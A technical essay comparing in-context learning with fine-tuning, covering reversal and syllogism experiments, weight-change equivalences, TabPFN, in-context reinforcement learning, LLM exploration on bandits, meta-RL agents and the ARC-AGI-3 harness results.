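One dataset, created by Berglund and colleagues to study reversals, describes fictional celebrities. A training sentence might say that Daphne Barrington is the director of "A Journey Through Time". In the test, the model sees the description and has to choose the right name from four. It was right almost every time when the whole dataset of 3,600 examples was in its context, but its accuracy was near zero after fine-tuning.

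Guessing would be right a quarter of the time, so the fine-tuned model must have had a bias towards wrong names. The training data also included other celebrities whose names sometimes came after their descriptions. Whatever the description, the model preferred names it had seen in that position. The near-zero score therefore reflects this bias as well as a failure to reverse what the model had learned.

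The researchers also fine-tuned the model on 100 invented comparisons, each written in ten sentences with different openings, and asked it to choose between "glon are less dangerous than femp" and "glon are more dangerous than femp". The model again did better with the facts in its context, but by a smaller margin. The made-up words may partly explain this, because replacing the celebrities' names with nonsense also made the model much worse at using its context.

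To test whether a model can combine statements, Lampinen and colleagues used 69 syllogisms such as "All glon are yomp. All troff are glon." The model had to pick the valid conclusion, "All troff are yomp", from six statements. It did better than chance after fine-tuning, and much better still with the syllogisms in its context. The researchers suggest that the fine-tuned model beat chance by association, because words that often occur together in the premises may also belong together in the conclusion. Association gives the right answer for some syllogisms but not for most.

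The largest dataset contained 2,200 short articles about 110 categories of animals and objects, with nonsense in place of every noun, verb and adjective. Fine-tuning did better than chance on reversals in this dataset. A model trained on "birds include eagles" can get some help with the reverse from a separate statement that eagles have wings. In-context learning still did better overall, even though the researchers put only an eighth of the articles in the prompt because the model handled very long contexts poorly. It had almost no advantage on categories for which the data stated only one fact.

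These results come mainly from one model, but Lampinen and colleagues expect them to hold for others because earlier work had found each of the effects in several models. Size matters, though, because a smaller version of Gemini, with 8 billion weights, did worse on some tests, including syllogisms, when the information was in its context than after fine-tuning.

The researchers then used in-context learning to improve the fine-tuning data. They prompted a language model to write out what follows from each sentence, so that "femp are more dangerous than glon" also produced "glon are less dangerous than femp". They also gave it the full dataset and asked what follows from combining each document with the rest. Fine-tuning on the original data plus these inferences worked about as well as in-context learning on the celebrity test, and in many cases better on the large dataset.

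This makes fine-tuning more useful, but it doesn't show that the model has become better at reversing facts stored in its weights. Once the training data contain the reversed sentence, the model can memorise it. The inference still happens in context, but before fine-tuning rather than when someone asks the question.

Splitting documents into separate sentences also helped when the data contained these added inferences. Lampinen and colleagues suspect that when an earlier sentence makes a later one easy to predict, training has little error left to correct. If so, in-context learning during training can reduce what the weights learn.

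Fine-tuning can generalise well when it teaches a way of using context. *Understanding Contextual Recall in Transformers* (2026) describes a model that had learned facts about many subjects but relied on grammatical cues to determine which kind of fact to give. After fine-tuning on example-based prompts about some of the subjects, the model could infer the kind of fact from examples for the other subjects too, without having learned any new facts.

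Fine-tuning also did better when Chlon and Huang tested GPT-2 on unseen passages of Shakespeare. With four other passages in its context, the model's loss was 6.98 to 7.23 bits per token, compared with 6.59 to 6.68 after a single training step on each. With 256 passages, the loss was at least 6.80 using the context, which could hold only the last 14, and about 5.7 after fine-tuning. The new passages share a style with the old ones but don't follow from them logically, so the model has no particular fact to look up. A stronger model might pick up the style from its context more easily than GPT-2 did.

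### A weight change that has the same effect as the context

Mathematically, the effect of a prompt can look very much like fine-tuning. Dherin, Munn and colleagues (2025), in *Learning without training*, studied a transformer block, which is an attention step followed by a small network. Let *W* be the first matrix of weights in that network. For a particular token, let *a* be the attention output without the context and *a_C* the output with it. The block gives the same result without the context if we change the weights by

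```
change in W = W (a_C − a) aᵀ / |a|²
```

This works because multiplying the change by *a* gives *W*(*a_C* − *a*), which is exactly what the context would have added to the layer's output. Suppose *W* is the single row (3, 1), *a* is (1, 0) and *a_C* is (1, 2). The layer outputs 3 × 1 + 1 × 2 = 5 with the context and 3 × 1 + 1 × 0 = 3 without it. The formula adds (2, 0) to the row, making it (5, 1), so the layer also outputs 5 without the context.

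The weight change that would reproduce the context's effect is a matrix of rank one, meaning a column of numbers multiplied by a row, and it is the smallest change that would do so. In a full transformer, each block needs its own change, plus an adjustment to a vector that the block adds to its output. Dherin and colleagues tested this on a ten-layer transformer trained on linear regression, and the outputs with the changed weights matched the outputs with the context to about one part in a million. The model never computes these changes, and its real weights stay fixed.

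The equation holds for any prompt and any weights, including the random weights of an untrained network, so it can't be evidence that a model has learned anything. Dherin and colleagues also write the changes from successive tokens as steps of gradient descent, but they acknowledge that any series of additions can take this form with a suitable loss for each step. The steps do match gradient descent on a regression problem when attention is simplified and the weights are specially chosen, much as they do in the constructions of von Oswald and colleagues.

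The required change also depends on the token being processed. In the small example, suppose another token gives (0, 1) without the context and (2, 1) with it. The output with the context is 3 × 2 + 1 × 1 = 7, but without the context the row (5, 1) gives only 1. A row of (5, 7) would work for both tokens, but a real layer receives far more different inputs than it has dimensions, so in general no single change can match the context's effect exactly on all of them.

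Fine-tuning makes one weight change, which has to work for every question. If the facts about femp are in the context, the equivalent weight change is different for "femp are more dangerous than" and "glon are less dangerous than", because it depends on what attention retrieves for those words. If the model is instead fine-tuned on the first sentence, the equation doesn't guarantee that the resulting change will help with the second. The two kinds of learning can therefore generalise as differently as Lampinen and colleagues found.

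A fixed change to the weights can still approximate the effect of the context well. Dherin and colleagues computed the exact changes for up to 100 inputs and looked for the single change that best fitted them. With this change, the accuracy of a one-layer transformer trained on linear regression approached its accuracy with the context on new inputs. They also found that the equivalent changes pointed in similar directions to those from ordinary fine-tuning. These results are encouraging for compressing prompts, but linear regression is a favourable case because one set of coefficients applies to every input. *A Simple Generalisation of the Implicit Dynamics of In-Context Learning* (2025) extends the equation and leaves models trained on language for future work.

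### One equation for both kinds of memory

Chlon and Huang claim to unify in-context learning and fine-tuning. They measure the gain from new data as the number of bits it saves when the model predicts the answers to new questions. For either method, the expected gain is

```
expected gain = I(Q; Z) + KL(P_Q || p_0) − decoding loss
```

Here *Z* is the memory, either the stored activations or the fine-tuned weights, and I(*Q*; *Z*) is the information it holds about the answer *Q*. The KL term, called prior repair, measures how far the model's original forecast *p_0* was from the overall frequencies of the answers, *P_Q*. The decoding loss is what the model loses by not making the best possible forecast from its memory.

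For example, the answer to an invented fact might be one of eight equally common words. If the model at first spreads a total probability of one quarter evenly over these words, learning which eight are possible saves 2 bits, and learning which of them is right saves another 3. If the model has both pieces of information but still gives the right word a probability of only one half, it has a decoding loss of 1 bit, so its gain is 4 bits instead of 5.

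Even a context with no information about the particular answer can provide the prior repair. Chlon and Huang use this to explain why examples with random labels help, as they did in Min and colleagues' experiments.

The equation is exact for every model because its three terms are defined to add up to the gain. It still gives a common unit for comparing the two methods, and it limits each method's gain to the prior repair plus the information the method stores. If one method's measured gain exceeds the other's limit, there is no need to try the other.

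The researchers tested this rule on a small transformer trained on linear regression, where they could calculate the limits. The rule settled 25 of 64 comparisons, all correctly. When all the examples fitted into the context, every fine-tuning schedule they tried made predictions worse. When the context could hold 8 or 16 examples, full fine-tuning began to outperform in-context learning once it had 16 times as many examples as the context could hold.

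None of this shows that the two methods generalise alike. Chlon and Huang note that ordinary high-precision fine-tuning usually produces different weights from different data, so in principle the weights retain the information in that data. If the context also holds all the data, any difference between the methods is a difference in decoding loss. A fine-tuned model that can't reverse the fact about femp would have the information it needs but be unable to use it. The equation counts this failure as decoding loss but doesn't predict it.

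Another of their results says more about the cause. During fine-tuning by plain gradient descent, each bit saved on the training text saves *r* bits on a test sentence, where

```
r = (g_test · g_train) / (g_train · g_train)
```

Each *g* is the direction in which changing the weights would most quickly make that text more probable. If the two directions are at right angles, *r* is zero, and at that moment training on one sentence does not make the other more probable. Chlon and Huang mention a fact and its reversal as an example. They did not measure this for a language model, but it would explain why fine-tuning on a fact in one order helps so little with the reverse order.

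### Methods between the two

Test-time training updates the weights on the examples in the prompt before the model answers. If the prompt has six solved examples, a program can hide each answer in turn, show the model the other five examples, and adjust the weights to make the hidden answer more probable. The model then answers the new question with the adjusted weights, usually with the examples still in its context. The program can restore the original weights afterwards, so learning by changing the weights can be as temporary as learning from a prompt. The method needs extra computation for every new task, and with so few examples the model may overfit.

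Some architectures have a memory that changes quickly as the model reads. In linear attention, the model can build a matrix by adding the outer product of each token's value and key. It then multiplies the next token's query by this matrix, just as it would with an ordinary weight matrix. We can call the matrix activations because it depends on the context, or fast weights because the model uses it like weights.

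*Nested Learning* orders the parts of a model by how often they update, from attention, which responds to every token, to the feedforward networks, which never change after training. The paper proposes adding a series of memory blocks that update at different rates between these extremes. If one block updated every hundred tokens and another every ten thousand, the faster one could learn about femp within a page, while the slower one would keep more lasting information. If the faster block then lost what it had learned, the model could partly recover it from the slower one.

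The paper's model, Hope, combines these blocks with a component that learns how to update itself. The paper reports promising results on tasks such as learning a new language and answering questions about new documents. It also describes pretraining as in-context learning with the entire training data as the context. This makes sense if both processes compress data into a memory, but the shared description doesn't show that both kinds of memory support the same inferences. Lampinen and colleagues found large differences between the two in an existing model.

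### Does learning have to last?

One objection to the term "in-context learning" is that nothing remains once the context is gone. We wouldn't normally say that a student had learned a list of facts if she could answer questions only with the list in front of her. Learning also usually builds up over time, but a model that starts each conversation from the same weights gets no better with experience. The objection that nothing lasts is different from Sewon Min's view that learning requires updates to the weights, because test-time training updates the weights without any lasting effect.

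But it is hard to say how long a change would have to last to count as learning. A hotel guest who learns her room number and forgets it a week later did learn it. How long a change lasts also depends as much on what people do with a model as on how it learns. A company can save a prompt and load it into every conversation for years, or fine-tune a model and delete it the same afternoon. And a lasting change can be poor learning, as it was for the fine-tuned model that stored facts about celebrities but couldn't use them in reverse.

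The comparison to the student's list is also misleading for some of what models do in context. A student who reads that femp are more dangerous than glon and concludes that glon are safer has done more than copy the list. *CL-bench* describes this as acquiring new knowledge from the context and applying reasoning abilities the model already had.

It seems better not to require a lasting change in the definition of learning. The bandit network of Wang and colleagues lost its information about a machine at the end of each episode, but it had still learned which lever was better. Such learning doesn't accumulate by itself, however. If a model works out a better method during one conversation, it will have to work it out again in the next, unless someone saves the context or trains on it.

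## What a learned ability to learn would mean for capabilities

Suppose someone invents a card game and has a language model play fifty rounds of it within one context. If the model can only recognize tasks it already knows, it will use tactics from the most similar game it knows and soon stop improving. Its abilities will depend on what its training covered. If it has a general learning rule, it should keep improving with experience, even if its training included nothing like this game.

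A model could also fall between these two cases. It could combine several familiar skills to play a game that is new as a whole, or it could have a learning rule that works for a wide range of games but fails on others. Still, the difference matters when testing a model before release. Tests of existing skills would reveal most of what a task locator can do, but a model with a general learning rule could acquire an ability during use that it lacked during testing.

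### A learned algorithm for tables

The clearest success so far is outside language. In *Accurate predictions on small data with a tabular foundation model*, Hollmann, Müller and colleagues (2025) trained a transformer called TabPFN to fill in missing values in a column of a table. A table might list the age, dose and blood pressure of 1,000 patients, and record for 900 of them whether they recovered. TabPFN reads the whole table and predicts the other 100 outcomes in a single pass with its weights fixed, whereas standard methods fit a new model to every table.

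All of TabPFN's training data were artificial. To make each table, a program drew a random graph of causes and effects and fed random numbers into the top. The numbers passed through small neural networks, decision trees and other functions, with noise added at each link. The program then chose some points in the graph as columns and another as the target. Some tables also had missing values or columns unrelated to the target. Training the network on about 100 million such tables took two weeks on eight consumer graphics cards.

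Hollmann and colleagues tested it on 57 real datasets with up to 10,000 rows and 500 columns. The strongest single competitor was CatBoost, which combines many decision trees. These are average scores, rescaled so that the best method on each dataset gets 1 and the worst gets 0:

| Method | Classification | Regression |
|---|---|---|
| TabPFN, default settings | 0.939 | 0.923 |
| TabPFN, tuned | 0.952 | 0.968 |
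| CatBoost, default settings | 0.752 | 0.872 |
| CatBoost, tuned | 0.822 | 0.875 |

With default settings, TabPFN took an average of 2.8 seconds per classification dataset and beat competitors that had four hours for tuning. This comparison is fairer than the one Vacareanu and colleagues made between language models and standard regression methods, because they left the standard methods at their default settings. However, TabPFN's results were reported as rescaled scores, which can make small differences look large, and CatBoost still won on some datasets.

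TabPFN matched the accuracy of CatBoost with default settings while using only half as many rows of data. Training on many tasks had therefore produced a learning rule that needs fewer examples than one of the best methods people have designed. The network can't have memorised the answers, because it had never trained on a real table.

The range of the rule is harder to judge, because the real datasets may lie inside the training family or close to it. The developers chose the graphs and functions to cover what they expected to find in real tables. They recommend other methods for larger tables and for targets that change very abruptly. TabPFN is also slow to make predictions once it has been given a table. With 10,000 rows and 10 columns, each new prediction takes 0.2 seconds, compared with 0.0002 seconds for CatBoost. The title of one study of medical data, *Established machine learning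 matches tabular foundation models in clinical predictions*, suggests that the advantage may not hold in every field.

Some newer models of this type train on real tables, which makes memorisation possible again. Capano and Böhler (2026), in *Probing Memorization of Tabular In-Context Learning*, tested one of them, ConTextTab. They fine-tuned it on a set of records, then gave it a context containing only copies of one record, each with a different possible label. This context gives no clue to the right label, so a model that favours the right label must be relying on its weights. Because some records are easy to guess, they compared the results with those of the model before fine-tuning.

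They found moderate signs of memorisation in 8 of 10 tasks. At best, their score ranked a record from the fine-tuning data above another record 67% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. But they had designed the training to encourage memorising, repeating the same records and contexts for up to 500 passes. When they mixed several datasets and varied the contexts, the number of affected tasks fell from five to one, and the effect appeared only after more passes than developers normally use. They tested only one model, which was not TabPFN. The results suggest that memorised rows are a small part of how such models work, though a model could still learn what real tables tend to look like by training on them.

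### Learning from reward in the context

TabPFN is given its examples, but a player of an unfamiliar game has to gather them, sometimes by making a move just to see what it does. Wang and colleagues' bandit network learned to do this through reinforcement learning. Laskin, Wang and colleagues (2022) trained a transformer to do it by imitation in *In-context Reinforcement Learning with Algorithm Distillation*.

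The researchers first ran ordinary reinforcement-learning algorithms on thousands of separate tasks and saved every action and reward, from the first unskilled attempts through to skilled performance. They then trained a transformer to predict the next action from the record up to that point. Because performance gradually improves over each record, the transformer has to work out what a slightly better player would do next to predict well.

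In one task, the player has to find an invisible key and then an invisible door in a 9-by-9 grid. The training records covered fewer than 2,000 of the 6,561 possible arrangements. With its weights fixed, the transformer reached nearly optimal play on arrangements that were mostly new to it. It needed a context two to four episodes long, because improvement would not be visible in a shorter one. A second transformer, trained only on records of expert play, mostly failed to explore or improve.

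The transformer also learned from fewer episodes than the algorithm it had imitated, partly because the algorithm spread its experience over many players running in parallel, while each record followed just one. But the advantage remained when the algorithm used a single player and the researchers kept only every tenth episode of its record. The transformer had apparently learned to improve in larger steps.

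Laskin and colleagues also tested how widely the rule applies, using a ten-armed bandit. In training, rewards were more likely on the odd-numbered arms 95% of the time, and in the test they were more likely on the even-numbered arms just as often. The transformer did nearly as well as UCB, the hand-designed algorithm it had imitated, while a network trained for reward by the RL² method did worse. This makes sense because training for reward encourages trying odd arms first, just as the fitted coin rule relied on its bag of coins. UCB has no preference for odd arms that the transformer could have copied.

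### Language models as explorers

None of this shows that ordinary language models can explore. In *Can Large Language Models Explore In-Context?*, Krishnamurthy, Harris and colleagues (2024) asked GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 2 to choose repeatedly among five buttons. One button paid out 60% of the time and each of the others 40%. The researchers varied the story, the wording, the layout of past results, and whether the model reasoned before it chose.

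In most set-ups, the model failed because it settled on a button early and never returned to the best one. In 5 of 10 runs with the simplest prompt, GPT-4 never pressed the best button in the second half of the run. A rule that always picks the button with the best average so far failed this way in 48% of runs, and UCB in only 2%. In a few set-ups, the model instead kept pressing all the buttons about equally often.

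Over 100 rounds, the simplest prompt nevertheless had a higher median reward than UCB, because some runs happened to settle on the best button. Its disadvantage became clear over 500 rounds. Krishnamurthy and colleagues also point out that the ten choices per casino in Coda-Forno and colleagues' experiment were too few to distinguish a good explorer from a rule that never explores.

The only set-up that worked on the five buttons gave GPT-4 a hint to explore, an instruction to reason step by step, and a summary of the number of presses and the average payout for each button. In 40 longer runs, 3% failed with the summary and 12% with the raw list of results. With the summary, an outside program did the tallying, and GPT-4 only had to decide how to use the results. These tallies preserve everything that matters for a bandit, but nobody may know what to tally in a more complicated task.

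*EVOLvE* (2024) reports the same weakness with raw histories. Training on demonstrations from good bandit algorithms let small models beat larger ones, though the best algorithms still did better. The results of Laskin and colleagues suggest one possible reason for the weakness. Most published text, much like their records of expert play, shows finished work and rarely includes every failed attempt.

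### Training agents to use their failures

Researchers have since trained language models directly to learn over several attempts. *Meta-RL Induces Exploration in Language Agents* (Jiang, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) describes a 4-billion-parameter model that had three tries at each task. After a failure, the model wrote a reflection and tried again with its earlier attempts in context. Training credited each action for rewards in later attempts as well as the current one, so the model could still get credit for an early move that only gathered information.

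The table compares this method with the best ordinary reinforcement learning, which rewards each attempt separately. Both methods used the same number of attempts in training. The figures are the shares of tasks solved within one, two or three tries:

| Task | Training | 1 try | 2 tries | 3 tries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sokoban (pushing boxes) | Separate attempts | 41.6% | 43.6% | 44.1% |
| Sokoban | Linked attempts | 42.4% | 52.0% | 55.9% |
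| Minesweeper | Separate attempts | 52.0% | 54.9% | 55.1% |
| Minesweeper | Linked attempts | 44.1% | 66.4% | 74.4% |
| Online shopping | Separate attempts | 73.4% | 74.6% | 75.2% |
| Online shopping | Linked attempts | 67.8% | 84.4% | 89.1% |

On Minesweeper and shopping, linked training made the first try worse and later tries much better, as one would expect if the model used its first try to gather information. Some of the gain could instead come from varied guessing, which will sometimes succeed on a second try by chance. Ordinary training made the model's play more uniform, so it tended to repeat its mistakes, while linked training preserved more variety. But variety can't explain all of the gain, because the untrained model varied its play the most and solved only 8.6% of Minesweeper boards in three tries.

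Jiang and colleagues also trained models on four kinds of household task in a text game and tested them on two others. Linked training raised the success rate from 58.1% to 81.0% on cooling an object and placing it somewhere, and from 36.0% to 50.2% on placing two objects. These tasks were only slightly different from the training tasks, which included heating an object and placing it somewhere.

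Lin, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling In-Context Online Learning Capability of LLMs via Cross-Episode Meta-RL*, put more distance between training and test. They trained on rock-paper-scissors, Minesweeper, Hangman, Wordle and Blackjack, and tested on mazes and on Mastermind, where the player has to work out a hidden sequence. For a model with 8 billion weights, these are the success rates on the third attempt:

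| Training | Maze | Mastermind |
|---|---|---|
| None beyond the original model | 22% | 27% |
| Separate attempts | 45% | 21% |
| Linked attempts | 55% | 59% |

A version with 14 billion weights matched the average score across the two games of GPT-5.2, a much stronger model in general. This is good evidence that practice at learning some games can improve the learning of others, but it is less clear how far the improvement transfers. Linked attempts helped most in Mastermind, which closely resembles Wordle because in both the player guesses a hidden sequence and gets structured feedback. In mazes, which are less like any of the training games, the advantage over separate attempts was only 10 points.

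Lin and colleagues also counted how many new squares of the maze the model visited on its second attempt after failing the first. The average was 1.6 for the original model, 4.1 after training on separate attempts and 4.7 after training on linked ones, so most of the extra exploration came from ordinary reinforcement learning on separate attempts. The model had presumably also read about mazes and Mastermind in pretraining, so the games were new only relative to its later training.

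Other groups are extending the approach. *MAGE* (2026) trains models over repeated games against a pool of opponents. *Meta-Reinforcement Learning with Self-Reflection for Agentic Search* (2026) applies the idea to agents that search for information, and can leave some attempts unrewarded so the agent can use them to explore.

### ARC-AGI-3: games without instructions

A harder test is to put a system into a game it has never seen and tell it nothing. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) describes such a benchmark from the ARC Prize Foundation. In earlier versions, the system had to infer a rule from pairs of inputs and outputs. In the new version, it has to discover how the game works and what counts as winning by making moves and observing what changes.

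When ARC Prize released the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark in March 2026, the best frontier model scored 0.50%, as rescored in April. In September, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% in one harness and 99.9% in another, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. A harness is the software that passes information between the game and the model, and the two differ in what the model can keep. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* explains that in the Standard harness, the model carries forward notes it chose to write. The Provider Adapter harness uses features designed by OpenAI to preserve the model's reasoning between moves and condense long histories.

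Astra appears to learn a great deal from short experience. ARC Prize reports that it reduced unfamiliar games to compact sets of logical rules, which it recorded in its own shorthand. On 96% of levels, it needed fewer actions than the median person tested. Greg Kamradt of ARC Prize, quoted in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, sees a step change in both how efficiently the model learns new environments and how well it solves them.

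The number of actions is an imperfect measure of learning, though. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), a report from before the release, equates efficiency in actions with efficiency in learning, but the count leaves out the computation between moves and depends on what the player already knows. A model that has practised on many games may need fewer moves, just as the fitted coin rule needed fewer flips than a histogram.

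### Where the gain came from

The two September scores came from the same weights, so the 37-point difference between them must come from the harness. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) described a similar effect in July with an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. No frontier model on the leaderboard had got past the first level of one game, but Sol solved all six levels once it could keep its earlier reasoning and condense its history.

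So 99.9% is the wrong figure for comparing Astra with models tested in the Standard harness. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* notes that many reports, including its own, compared 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%, which came from the Standard harness. With both models in the Standard harness, the score rises from 7.8% to 62.7%, which is still a very large increase.

However, the harness's contribution shouldn't be subtracted as unrelated to learning, because a system with fixed weights can learn only through what it keeps in its context. Resetting the bandit network's hidden state after every pull would have ruined its performance too. The adapter's advantage suggests that Astra could learn more from its experience than the Standard harness allowed. It also means that a safety test with a poor memory set-up could seriously underestimate what the same weights can do.

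Longer reasoning seems to explain little of the adapter result. TNW reports that Astra scored 96.7% in the adapter even with its reasoning effort set to none, 34 points above its score at maximum effort in the Standard harness. Reasoning may matter more when the model has to reconstruct its earlier conclusions from its notes.

The contribution of training is the hardest to estimate. The test games aren't public, so Astra is unlikely to have memorised their solutions, but a developer could train a model on large numbers of similar games. Jiang, Lin and their colleagues show that such training helps. The result would still count as learning to learn, but it would be weaker evidence that the model can learn many kinds of task, because a model that is very good at learning small grid games might still be slow to learn an unfamiliar trade.

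Two experiments would help separate these explanations. In one, after each level of a game, researchers would erase everything the model had kept. If it did just as well on the next level, it must have been relying on its weights. In the other, they would train two copies of a model, one with practice on invented games and one without, and compare how quickly each improves on tasks that aren't games.

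### Can notes replace learning in the weights?

Lin and colleagues describe current models as static after deployment, because the models rarely get better at a task with use the way a person does. Continual learning, in which a system keeps acquiring skills without losing old ones, would remove this limit. Researchers disagree about whether continual learning requires changing a model's weights.

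Lin and colleagues consider continual learning through weight updates an open problem and in-context learning a promising alternative. They expect longer contexts or added memory to extend their method beyond three attempts. *Nested Learning* instead proposes that parts of the network keep updating after training.

Several results favour notes. When Jiang and colleagues kept only the model's written reflections and dropped the record of its moves, success on Minesweeper rose from 74.4% to 80.5%. With the record alone, it was 69.5%. It is encouraging for fitting long experience into a limited context that the shorter reflections were more useful than the full record. Notes also have an advantage over fine-tuning, because Lampinen and colleagues found that models usually draw better inferences from facts in their context than from facts they were fine-tuned on.

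The first problem with notes is limited space. An agent that read and wrote 100,000 tokens a day would fill a million-token context in ten days, and would then have to discard or condense something. A model also may not use a long context well. In Salim and colleagues' translation tests, the benefit of adding text levelled off well before the context was full.

Condensing works only if the model can tell what will matter later and can put it into words. The tallies in the bandit experiment are the ideal case, because a few numbers contain everything relevant in the history. The rules of a grid game also fit into a short list. But an experienced editor may not be able to write down enough of what she knows about prose for a novice to edit as well as she does. Chlon and Huang's GPT-2 likewise picked up Shakespeare's style better from fine-tuning than from its context, though this might not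 hold for a stronger model.

Learning in context and training the weights can also be combined. An agent could learn in its context during the day and write down its conclusions, and its developers could train the weights on those conclusions overnight. Lampinen and colleagues did something similar when they had a model draw inferences in context and then fine-tuned on them. Test-time training combines the two faster, by adjusting the weights to the examples in a prompt. With these methods, new training could still overwrite earlier skills.

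The disagreement is about skills that take people months to acquire, and the available experiments are too short to settle it. The agents of Jiang, Lin and their colleagues had three attempts at a task, and Astra's notes in the Standard harness last for one game. Researchers could run a longer test by giving three copies of a model the same long series of related jobs. One copy would keep notes, another would be trained on its own experience, and the third would do both. The researchers would then measure how well each copy handles a job that depends on something it learned near the start.
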